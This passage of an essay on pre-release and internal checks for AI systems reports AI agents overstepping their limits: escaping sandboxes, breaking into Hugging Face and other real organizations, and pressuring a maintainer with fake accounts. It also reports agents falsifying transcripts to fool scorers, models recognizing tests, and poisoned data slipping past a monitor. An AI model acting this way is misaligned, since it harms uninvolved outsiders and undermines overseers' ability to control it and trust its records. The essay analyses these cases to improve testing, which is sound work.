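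How far a pass can be trusted depends at least as much on the pool of candidates as on the correlation. At a latent correlation of 0.3, a rule requiring 14 passes out of 20 clears 6.6% of faulty candidates and 98.3% of acceptable ones. In Pollanen's pool, the rule would release 66 faulty models and 10 acceptable ones. In a pool where only one model in ten is faulty, as in the cost example in the previous section, 99.3% of the released models would be acceptable. A developer that has already repaired its model and brings one version to the check is probably closer to the second pool. The figure of thousands of tests applies to a developer searching for a few good models among many bad ones.

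### Choosing among 500 checkpoints

In Pollanen's worked example of such a search, a team has 500 checkpoints from its training runs and expects about 10 to be acceptable. It has 12 tests with the same error rates as before and guesses that their latent correlation is 0.2. The table shows the expected results if that guess is right and if the true correlation is 0.4.

| Rule and latent correlation | Acceptable models kept | Expected faulty releases | Reliability |
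|---|---|---|---|
| 11 of 12, correlation 0.2 | 86% | 2.3 | 79% |
| 12 of 12, correlation 0.2 | 62% | 0.4 | 94% |
| 11 of 12, correlation 0.4 | 86% | 12.8 | 40% |
| 12 of 12, correlation 0.4 | 69% | 4.3 | 62% |

No rule reaches 99%, so the team has to accept a lower standard or find better tests. If it requires a system to pass all 12 tests and its guess about the correlation is wrong, it should expect about ten times as many faulty releases. To reach 99%, it would need 22 tests at a correlation of 0.2 and 216 at 0.4.

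The team could avoid guessing by running its tests on models already known to be acceptable or faulty, but the rule of three means it would need a very large number of them. In one of Pollanen's calculations, with the original pool of 100 faulty models for each acceptable one, a team choosing among 20 possible rules would need about 221,000 known faulty models, and all of them would have to fail. No developer has nearly that many independent models to test.

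Even a certified rule's guarantee covers only a typical model that passes the check. The guarantee does not apply if the team then releases the passing model with the best score, for much the same reason that reusing held-out data inflates a score.

### What a model answers and what it does

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's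 maintainer to accept it. The attack caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

To find out why this happened, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) replayed the incident in a simulation. During long tasks, software periodically condenses a model's earlier work into a summary, and the model continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue while another program imitated the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

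After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when the researchers let it continue the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, if asked, they answered that attacking would cause real harm. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models. Still, a release check made up of questions about right and wrong could easily pass a model that behaves badly in the middle of a long task.

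The researchers also built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and counted how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. When a model stopped, they read its written reasoning to see why.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
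| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 would both pass a check that failed any model that attempted a delivery, but neither pass is fully reassuring. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it ran into practical obstacles or expected to. A more capable model might get around those obstacles, and OpenAI's two later models did attempt deliveries.

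Opus 5.5 may have behaved well because it recognized the test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test, a test of whether a model acts as intended, in only 2% of runs. Anthropic's newer models raised it much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better training. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree on this point.

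Recognizing a simulation can also make a model look worse than it is. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that its tools' results were fabricated, so it might have acted differently on the real internet. But the institute recommends treating such behavior as important evidence. In the original incident, Mythos 5 wrote that its target was simulated while it was attacking a real person.

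### Measuring whether models recognize tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 746 records of models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions. They showed each record to a model and asked up to five questions, such as whether the user seemed to need the answer for a practical task. A record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

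The researchers summarized the results with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

A set of questions that worked well for one model could lower another's AUROC by as much as 0.08. A tester who uses one fixed set may therefore conclude that a model is worse at recognizing tests than it is.

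These scores show how well models can recognize a test when asked to look for one. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted, assuming the models answer honestly. The experiment did not measure whether models behave differently when they recognize a test, which matters most for a release check.

Evidence is mixed on whether a model's thoughts about being tested change its behavior. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews a 2025 experiment by Schoen and colleagues, in which adding or removing such thoughts changed how often a model took covert actions. But Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that the same kind of intervention had at most small effects on the answers of openly available reasoning models. The effect probably depends on the model and the behavior. Awareness of being tested may also affect behavior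 when the written reasoning never mentions a test, and these interventions would miss that.

### Realistic tests and model internals

One response is to make tests harder to recognize. OpenAI researchers have proposed taking real conversations, deleting the last answer and having the new model write a replacement. The user's messages are genuine, but the earlier answers still come from another model. Li and colleagues had models rewrite up to nine of the final messages, and found that the original model's style still affected how test-like a conversation seemed. The method also works better for chat than for long tasks on a computer, where a tester would have to imitate websites, files and other people convincingly.

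Another response is to look inside the model. A language model represents its input as lists of numbers, called activations, which change from layer to layer. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that looks for a pattern in them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could distinguish test prompts from real-use prompts in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Testers could use a probe to detect when a model recognizes a test without saying so, though at that level of accuracy the probe would make many mistakes.

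Researchers can also change a model's activations. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. They already knew both of that model's behaviors, but testers of an ordinary model would not know whether the adjustment had revealed its normal behavior or produced a new one. Earlier work by Abdelnabi and Salem found that the size and even the direction of such adjustments' effects varied across models.

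Both methods require access to the model's internal numbers, which outside testers of commercial models often lack. A simpler step is to report, alongside a model's score, how often it recognized the test. If it often did, the check could return "inconclusive" instead of "pass". One outside evaluator has already declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation. Returning "inconclusive" is sensible in such cases, but a developer whose models keep getting better at recognizing tests might never get a pass.

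### Days or months to test

Better tests take time. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that OpenAI allowed six months of testing for GPT-4 but only days for o3, released in April 2025. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some testers had less than a week and that one called the approach "reckless". Both articles rely on a *Financial Times* investigation, which cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). These people said that testing was less thorough and had fewer resources, and they attributed the hurry to competition.

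The dates for Claude Mythos Preview give a rough figure for testing time in 2026. Anthropic published the system card six weeks after it first used an early version internally, so tests of the final version can have taken at most about six weeks. The voluntary US framework allows up to 30 days for government review. Both periods are longer than a few days and much shorter than six months.

A short testing period can be adequate because computers can run thousands of trials at once, but reading the results takes longer. If a tester needs half an hour to read the record of one long task, ten testers working 40 hours a week can read 800 records a week. If all 800 show no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.4% on the failure rate. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 records and almost four weeks. An AI model could read the records faster, but it would also make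 mistakes.

Testers in a hurry may also underestimate what a model can do. Raising the limit on how much computing an AI agent may use changes its measured abilities and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve, according to a summary in UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*. A developer that must show its model cannot carry out a cyberattack could therefore pass by stopping the test early. The specification should state how much time and computing the model gets, along with the threshold.

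### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

Release checks for language models are too new to have much of a track record. Checks on medical devices that use AI have a longer one, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorized such devices since 1995. Nearly all of them went through 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The process does not require a trial that follows new patients.

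*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 cleared devices with the FDA's recall records. It found 182 recalls, involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. A few devices had many recalls each, so the share of devices recalled in their first year, about 3.4%, is more informative.

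Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for company type, medical specialty and clearance period. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch sooner. Public companies may also sell more units, which would give hospitals more chances to notice a fault.

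A newer study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), gives weaker support for the link between validation and recalls. It followed 903 devices, 43 of which were recalled. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for those with one. But after accounting for other differences, the researchers estimated that a typical device's chance of being recalled within a year was 4.9% without such a study and 3.7% with one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped heavily. The most commonly reported problems among recalled devices concerned how people used them, which a test of the software alone would probably miss.

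Neither study can show how often the FDA's check is wrong. Some recalls are for physical hazards or labeling problems unrelated to the AI, and some faulty devices stay on the market because nobody notices the fault, so a recall rate of 6.3% could be higher or lower than the share of cleared devices that are faulty. The studies also can't show that validation prevents recalls, since careful companies may both validate their devices and build better ones. Both studies include only devices the FDA authorized, so they can't show how many faulty devices it stopped or how many good ones it turned away.

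## Checking the data and the training run

A fault found early takes less work to fix, because no one has built on it yet, and its source is easier to find, because the team has made fewer decisions. Suppose a lender's model fails the release check because its training data contain too few women. The lender has to collect more records, train the model again and repeat every test. If someone had counted the records before training began, the only extra work would have been collecting more of them.

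### The cost of a late fix

Software engineers have believed for decades that late fixes are expensive. The best-known figures come from Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*, which drew on large projects at IBM, Bell Labs and other companies. A mistaken requirement that costs 1 unit to correct while the team is writing requirements costs about 5 during design, 10 during coding and 50 during testing. On larger projects, the increase reached a hundredfold before delivery.

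Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, looked for the evidence behind such numbers. One later table cited nine sources for them, but only Boehm's book used real project data, and several of the others were made-up examples. The researchers then tested the claim on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers timed their own work and recorded when each defect was introduced and removed. The table gives the median minutes per defect. Unit tests check small pieces of a program, integration tests check the pieces together, and system tests check the whole program.

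| Defect introduced during | Removed in first review | In unit tests | In integration tests | In system tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Coding | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 |

None of the differences within a row was statistically significant. The only significant increase in the data was for mistakes made in planning. These took 8 minutes to fix in a requirements review and 24 minutes in unit tests, a threefold increase that is far below a factor of 50.

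The projects were not typical of all software, though. Every team used the same development method, which puts a lot of effort into finding mistakes early, and two of the paper's four authors worked for the institute that promotes it. The median project lasted 61 days and had six people. The records also stop at delivery, so they do not measure what a defect costs once customers have the software. Menzies and colleagues conclude only that the rule is not universal. They suggest that it may still hold for very large systems, and that modern tools may have made late changes easier in other systems.

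### Retraining and repair

A programmer can often fix a mistaken requirement by editing the lines of code that depend on it. A model has no equivalent lines to edit, because each training example slightly changes many of its parameters. The sure way to remove a bad example's influence is to retrain the model without it. Whether Boehm's figures or the flatter ones apply to a model therefore depends on how much retraining costs.

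A lending model may train in minutes, so fixing it late may cost little more than fixing it early unless the lender has to find new data. But if a fault in a leading language model's pre-training data means retraining from scratch, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars, 50 times the cost of an early fix seems a low estimate.

The value of checking the data depends heavily on whether fine-tuning can really remove a fault found later. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that a developer's data contain a fault serious enough to block release, and that a check would find half of such faults. On average, the check saves 5% of the cost of a late repair. That is $10 million if the repair means repeating a $200 million training run, but $5,000 if a $100,000 round of fine-tuning is enough.

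Some evidence suggests that it can. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents propose further training to correct ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best proposals significantly reduced the failures and largely preserved the models' general abilities. But according to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the tests are only proxies for misbehavior in the real world. The researchers also did not examine whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

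Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave in many unrelated ways, a problem called *emergent misalignment*. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a roundup of research papers, describes a study of three remedies. All three suppressed the misbehavior on the standard test, but it came back when prompts resembled the bad training data.

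For a release check, a repair that only appears to work is worse than one that plainly fails. The developer finds a fault, fine-tunes the model and sees a clean result on the second test, but the fault survives under conditions the test does not cover. Removing the bad data before training avoids this risk. This seems to me a stronger argument for early checks than the cost of repairs, and it applies to cheap models as well as expensive ones.

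### Fairness tests on data and on models

Some fairness tests need only the data. Suppose that in a lender's records, 80% of the men and 72% of the women repaid their loans. The difference is 8 percentage points and the ratio is 0.9. The lender can calculate both measures before training a model, and again afterwards from the model's predictions.

Shome, Cruz and van Deursen (2024), in *Data vs. Model Machine Learning Fairness Testing*, examined whether bias measured in the training data predicts bias in the trained model. They used five public datasets of 1,000 to 45,222 records, covering German borrowers, criminal defendants, medical spending, bank marketing and US incomes. They compared groups by sex, race or age, trained four common types of model, and repeated each combination 50 times with a different random selection of training data, for 1,600 rounds in all. They counted the data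 test and the model test as agreeing when a more biased selection of data tended to produce a more biased model.

The tests mostly agreed when each model trained on a random 60% of the available training data, which noticeably changed the mix of people from round to round. They also mostly agreed when the researchers compared training sets of different sizes. They agreed only weakly when every model trained on the full training set. Shome and colleagues think that models with more data learn to avoid some of the bias in it. Another possible explanation is that large selections from the same dataset overlap heavily, so the measured bias in the data hardly changes, which leaves little variation to compare with changes in the model's bias.

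The tests disagreed when the researchers changed which features, or input columns, the model could use. The data test uses only each person's group and outcome, so adding or deleting a column for education cannot change its result. A data test would therefore have missed the problem at Upstart, where the dispute was about the choice of inputs.

A model can be more biased than its data, though Shome and colleagues consider this unlikely. Suppose a lender has records for 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 800 of each repaid. The model's only input is whether the applicant has been in the same job for a long time.

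| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid, long in job | 760 | 640 |
| Repaid, short time in job | 40 | 160 |
| Defaulted, long in job | 60 | 60 |
| Defaulted, short time in job | 140 | 140 |

The data test finds no difference between men and women, since 80% of each group repaid. Among men and women together, 92% of those who had been in a job for a long time repaid, compared with 42% of the others. A model that approves anyone more likely than not to repay will therefore approve the people who had been in a job for a long time and refuse the rest. It approves 82% of men and 70% of women. It wrongly refuses 40 of the 800 creditworthy men (5%) and 160 of the 800 creditworthy women (20%).

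The group error gap is 15 percentage points. A test of the outcomes alone could not have found it, because a model has to make decisions before anyone can count its errors. The data test is still worth running because it takes very little effort and can give early warning when new records differ from old ones. The model still needs to be tested even if the data test finds no problems.

Developers who use fairness tools already seem to check at more than one stage. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (Das, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) studied 204 public code repositories that used at least one of 13 fairness libraries. Of these repositories, 66% used the tools after data labeling, 63% after feature extraction (the step that prepares a model's inputs), and 43% after model evaluation. Most used them at several stages.

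These percentages are weak evidence about practice in banks or hospitals, because about 71% of the repositories were tutorials or experiments. The researchers identified the stages by searching for keywords, and one of their examples of a tool at the data stage was a file-conversion function unrelated to fairness. The study also cannot show which stage works best. Its more useful finding may come from 4,212 posts in the libraries' discussion pages, where developers struggled to work out what fairness meant in their own setting, a problem that moving the check earlier does not solve.

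### Screening data for safety

Developers of language models also screen training data for dangerous or worrying content. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested such screening by having Claude write training examples meant to make a small research model misaligned while getting past a monitor like the ones Anthropic uses in production. Claude could practice against the monitor, and it succeeded when given enough attempts.

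The experiment shows that data can look harmless to a monitor and still teach a model to misbehave, so passing the screen is weak evidence about the resulting model. It does not show how often ordinary data do this by accident. The researchers also deliberately favored the attacker by allowing practice against the monitor, which someone trying to poison a company's data would not normally get. Screening is also only one of several defenses. Anthropic can use the examples to improve its monitors, although an opponent could then practice against the improved ones.

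This result also weakens the claim that a fault's source is easier to see early. The claim holds for a missing group or a wrong label, which a person can find by looking at the data, but much less so when the harmful property is not visible in any single example. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes earlier research that traced features linked to emergent misalignment back to documents in the pre-training data. These documents seemed to matter because they had a question-and-answer structure or contained phrasing typical of a language model, which a reviewer looking for dangerous content would have had no reason to flag.

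*Follow the Gradient* investigates a way to trace the behavior back to the training data. Researchers can calculate a gradient for any piece of text, which describes how training on that text would change the model's numbers. They test whether the gradients of insecure-code examples resemble those of the harmful answers that the model later gives. If the resemblance proved reliable, a team whose model failed a release check could use it to look for the responsible data. The method needs a trained model and a known bad behavior, so it would help with repairs after a failed check but could not replace the check.

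Between screening the data and testing the finished model, a developer can test checkpoints. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) reports that Claude 4 was the first model family Anthropic assessed for alignment during training. The assessment revealed several problems, including a tendency to take harmful actions in fictional dilemmas. A developer that finds such a problem halfway through a run can change the rest of the training and avoid paying for a second run.

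Checkpoints also help locate a fault. Suppose a team saves 64 of them at equal intervals and finds bad behavior in the last one but not in the model it started from. It can test the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Six tests narrow the change to the interval between two neighboring checkpoints, which is a sixty-fourth of the training run. This works if the behavior persists once it appears. Even then, the cause may lie earlier, in data that had no visible effect at first. The team could run the same search after a failed release check if it has kept the checkpoints.

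If developers keep adjusting the training until the checkpoints do well on a test, that test stops being independent of the model, just as held-out data do when a team reuses them. The release check therefore needs tests that nobody used during training.

### Certified training

Certified training goes further by training the model to meet the specification. At each step, a verifier calculates how badly the model might break the specification, and the training program adjusts the model to reduce that amount.

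A lender might want its decision to stay the same if an approved applicant were up to two years older or younger. The model gives each applicant an approval score and a refusal score, and the higher one determines the decision. For one applicant, the verifier calculates that across this age range the approval score lies between 0.40 and 0.90 and the refusal score between 0.20 and 0.60. In the worst case, the refusal score is higher by 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, so the verifier cannot prove the specification. If the ranges after some adjustments are 0.50 to 0.80 for approval and 0.20 to 0.45 for refusal, the worst-case difference is 0.45 − 0.50 = −0.05. The approval score is then higher at every age in the range, so the proof succeeds.

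The program has to pursue accuracy at the same time, so it minimizes a weighted sum:

total loss = κ × ordinary loss + (1 − κ) × worst-case loss.

The weight κ lies between 0 and 1. Setting it to 1 gives ordinary training, and setting it to 0 trains the program without regard to accuracy on the original examples.

The method often makes a model less accurate, partly because the verifier approximates. The highest refusal score and the lowest approval score in the example may occur at different ages, in which case no applicant would produce the worst case, but the program still corrects the model for it. Singh and colleagues explain that this correction pushes the model toward simple, nearly linear behavior over the range of inputs in the specification, which can conflict with accuracy.

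In practice, the crudest kind of verifier, which tracks only a lower and an upper bound for each number in the network, gives the best results. More precise verifiers ought to help, but they make the training problem harder to solve and can be too slow for larger networks. The crude kind needs so little computation that researchers have used it to train networks on datasets as large as ImageNet, but its bounds can be uselessly wide at the start of training. Researchers can address this by starting with a very small range of inputs and widening it gradually, which takes extra time.

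How much the method reduces accuracy varies widely. Singh and colleagues report results for CITRUS, a certified training method that guards against an attacker who adds the same slight pattern to every image. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the network was right 99.04% of the time on unaltered images, with a proven accuracy of 95.61% under attack. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, the figures were 63.12% and 39.88%. Ordinary networks score well above 90% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, so few companies would accept that trade-off. But accuracy and robustness don't always conflict. On data from self-driving cars, another method achieved both high accuracy and robustness to geometric changes, such as rotation.

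Certified training makes a proof more likely to succeed, but the finished model still has to be verified. To preserve accuracy, some methods pass only a small part of the input range through the verifier during training, so their bounds can miss outputs that the model produces. That is acceptable during training, but the verifier has to cover the whole range at release.

### Safety by construction

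A more ambitious view is that developers should build models that are safe from the start and need no testing afterward. Engineers already use formal methods to generate some programs that meet a specification by construction. In *Trustworthy AI*, Wing (2020) asks whether they could similarly guarantee a property such as fairness by adding it as a constraint during training.

A formal guarantee would cover every case at once, which makes it attractive given the sample sizes in the last section. In *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, Urban and Miné (2021) found that most formal methods for machine learning dealt with trained networks, and that researchers often neglected data preparation and training. Work on these stages may still have much to gain.

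But a guarantee of this kind depends on assumptions about data. Wing writes the claim as D, M ⊨ P, meaning that model M has property P given data D. D has to include the cases the model will be used on, which nobody has seen yet, so the developer must assume something about them. Wing points out that these may be the same assumptions that went into building the model. For example, a lender might base both the model and the guarantee on the assumption that next year's applicants will resemble last year's. If a recession makes that assumption false, neither will be reliable. A test on newer applicants could at least reveal the mistake.

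People also have to be able to state the property precisely, and Wing doubts that this is possible for all the properties they want. A release check is less limited, because expert reviewers can object to behavior that no formula describes.

Finally, a guarantee about a trained model may no longer hold after the model is changed, for example by compression. Aviation has a rule for a similar problem. A program called a compiler translates the source code that programmers write into the binary code that the aircraft's computer runs. Urban and Miné explain that under the industry's standard, a check on the source code does not count for the binary code unless the compilation is certified too. Similarly, a property that held at the end of training needs a new proof or test after the model is compressed.

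Aviation also suggests that building safety in and testing for it are compatible. Its engineers use a compiler with a mathematical proof of correctness, separate tools that prove the absence of certain errors, and conventional reviews and tests. The Seldonian algorithms described earlier combine the two approaches on a small scale by searching for a fair model and then testing it.

### Faults that only one kind of check finds

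Early checks are most valuable for finding faults that the training and test data share. If both have wrong labels, missing groups or a badly chosen target, the release check can end up measuring the system against a flawed standard. Screening the data may also find the tampered examples behind a backdoor. Removing bad data before training avoids a later repair that only hides the fault.

A release check finds faults that care with the data cannot rule out, because they do not exist or do not show until the system is finished. These include differences in error rates between groups caused by the choice of inputs, misbehavior learned from data that looked harmless, changes that harm a model only in combination, and the effects of any change made after training.

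A team that can do only one early check should probably examine its held-out data, because a mistake there can invalidate the test results for every version of the model. For a lender, this check can be small. If an independent reviewer examines 300 randomly chosen labels and finds no errors, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1% for the error rate. The reviewer should check 300 labels from each group, because a low overall error rate can hide a high rate among the people with the fewest records.

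## Harm from internal use before release

A release check cannot prevent harm that happens before it. This hardly matters for a lender, because its model cannot lead to anyone being refused a loan until it is used to score real applicants. But the developer of a language model may use it internally for months before release. The fifth premise, that little serious harm occurs before release, is therefore much less certain for language models.

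METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) that testing a model just before release is not enough. A powerful model can endanger people who have never used it, even while its developer keeps it private. By contrast, testing just before sale makes sense for cars and toys because the main danger is to the customer.

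Someone could steal the model's weights. As with an open-weight release, nobody could then recall the copies, and the thief may get a version without safeguards. This risk lasts as long as the developer stores the weights, even if it pauses the model's use. Employees could also misuse a model, and outsiders cannot object if they do not know it exists. The model could also act against its developer's intentions, for example by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to an outside computer. METR warned that this could happen even during training.

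METR accepted that testing before release prevents many harms and is probably necessary. It also wanted developers to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use, protect model weights better, monitor what their models do inside the company, and disclose more about unreleased models. Its argument was mostly about what might happen, but eighteen months later there was an example of the third danger involving OpenAI's models.

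### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several models could exploit software flaws. It ran tens of thousands of agents, each working on one task, and meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. Some found a way to exchange messages, got online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behavior to training runs in May.

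| Date in 2026 | Stage | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | Training | An agent left a note for other agents on a shared internal service |
| May 26 | Training | An agent reached the internet without permission |
| July 4–8 | Security response | Heavy agent activity brought the service down; staff rebuilt it, which also erased the messages |
| July 8 | Evaluation | Agents set up a new message board |
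| July 11–12 | Evaluation | Agents broke into Hugging Face's servers |
| July 13–19 | Evaluation | Agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters |
| July 19–21 | Security response | An alert led OpenAI to the agents, and it disclosed its part in the break-in |

The alert came 68 days after the first note. Hugging Face had publicly reported the break-in three days before the alert, without knowing who was behind it.

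Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organization, examined the agents' records at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark. They had already found the answers by cheating, but they believed the automated scorer would also check how they got those answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores. Some agents reasoned that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task and took part anyway.

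According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and login credentials, but did not affect OpenAI's customers. The agents could have done far more damage with that access, but they still broke into a company that had not agreed to take part in any test. The break-in makes it hard to defend the premise that the most capable models do no harm before release.

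### Break-ins during Anthropic's tests

Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own between July 30 and September 9, 2026. In each, a Claude model broke into a real organization's systems during a cybersecurity test. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error left the test environment connected to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

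In its September account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. The UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5, described earlier, was a separate incident.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organization GovAI, notes that Anthropic's incidents initially went undetected. It also cites a report that a Meta model compromised another company's systems after a similar configuration error.

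Anthropic's models had been told that their targets were simulated, which makes their behavior somewhat less alarming than that of the OpenAI agents that recognized they were attacking a real company. But at all three companies, a model harmed outsiders while its developer was testing it.

### Why a final test came too late

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only a model's final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only that checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it began much earlier. Apollo studies whether AI models deceive their developers. It was preparing to place its own staff inside AI companies, so it had an interest in this conclusion, but the facts of the incident support it.

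OpenAI never intended to release the research model that drove the attack, so no release check would have examined it. The model also ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products, so even if OpenAI had planned to release it, a passing result for the public version would have revealed little about the version in the test.

The attack also depended on how many agents were running. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out of its environment. A tester who runs one agent will almost certainly see nothing unusual. With 1,200 agents, the chance that at least one finds a way out is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%, and if the agents can exchange messages, that one can tell the rest.

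Some of the failure had little to do with the model. An OpenAI team noticed unauthorized internet access and messages between agents in late May. The leaders who handled the security problem in early July did not know about the message board or realize how much the agents were communicating. Testing the model cannot reveal that one team has failed to warn another. Apollo Research argues more generally that many risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. It adds that models may recognize a final test and behave better during it.

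Evaluating a model can itself be dangerous. To learn whether a model can break into computer systems, testers have it try, often with its safeguards off. By the rule of three, they need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a behavior that occurs once in 1,000 runs. If they see it, the model has actually done it, and only the test environment keeps it from affecting the outside world.

If 3,000 runs produce an average of three escape attempts and the environment stops 99% of attempts, the average number of escapes is 0.03, which may be acceptable. This calculation assumes that each attempt is independent. If one agent can pass its method to the others, a single escape may lead to hundreds.

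A developer can reduce this risk by applying a conformity check to the test environment before putting a model in it. The specification could be that no program inside can reach the internet or another agent's workspace. Security staff would try both, and the evaluation would not start if either attempt succeeded. This check would probably have exposed Anthropic's configuration errors, but it might have missed the flaws that OpenAI's agents used, which nobody had known about.

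Better test design would also help, because an agent with an impossible task and no acceptable way to give up has few options besides cheating. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident.

The incident also casts some doubt on the records testers rely on. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so that the recorded command differed from the one that had run. The changes were small, and the agents made them to fool the scorer. Testers who use unverified transcripts in a release check could still be reading evidence that the model has altered.

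A release check is still useful when some harm occurs earlier. Let b be the share of a faulty model's total harm that occurs before release. In the earlier cost example, if nobody would otherwise stop the fault, the gain falls from 7 to 7 × (1 − b), which exceeds the cost of 1.45 as long as b is below about 79%. A developer should keep the check but would need a second safeguard for the earlier harm.

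### A check before internal use

The most direct second safeguard is another conformity check before the developer's own staff start relying on the model. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview was an early example. This check would need different specifications from the release check. A public chatbot must refuse to help strangers build weapons, while an agent with access to the company's servers must stay within its permissions and not interfere with monitoring.

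Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) offers a starting point. It lists four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence in order to continue developing frontier models safely. They concern subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods its developer uses to align or control it or its successors:

- Training did not reward subversion.
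- Demanding tests found no tendency toward it.
- The model never attempted it during internal use.
- The developer would detect reasoning that led to it.

These claims still need thresholds before anyone can pass or fail a model on them. Developers also cannot test the third until internal use begins. A developer could approve a model for limited internal use based on the other three, then widen its access if the record continues to show no problems.

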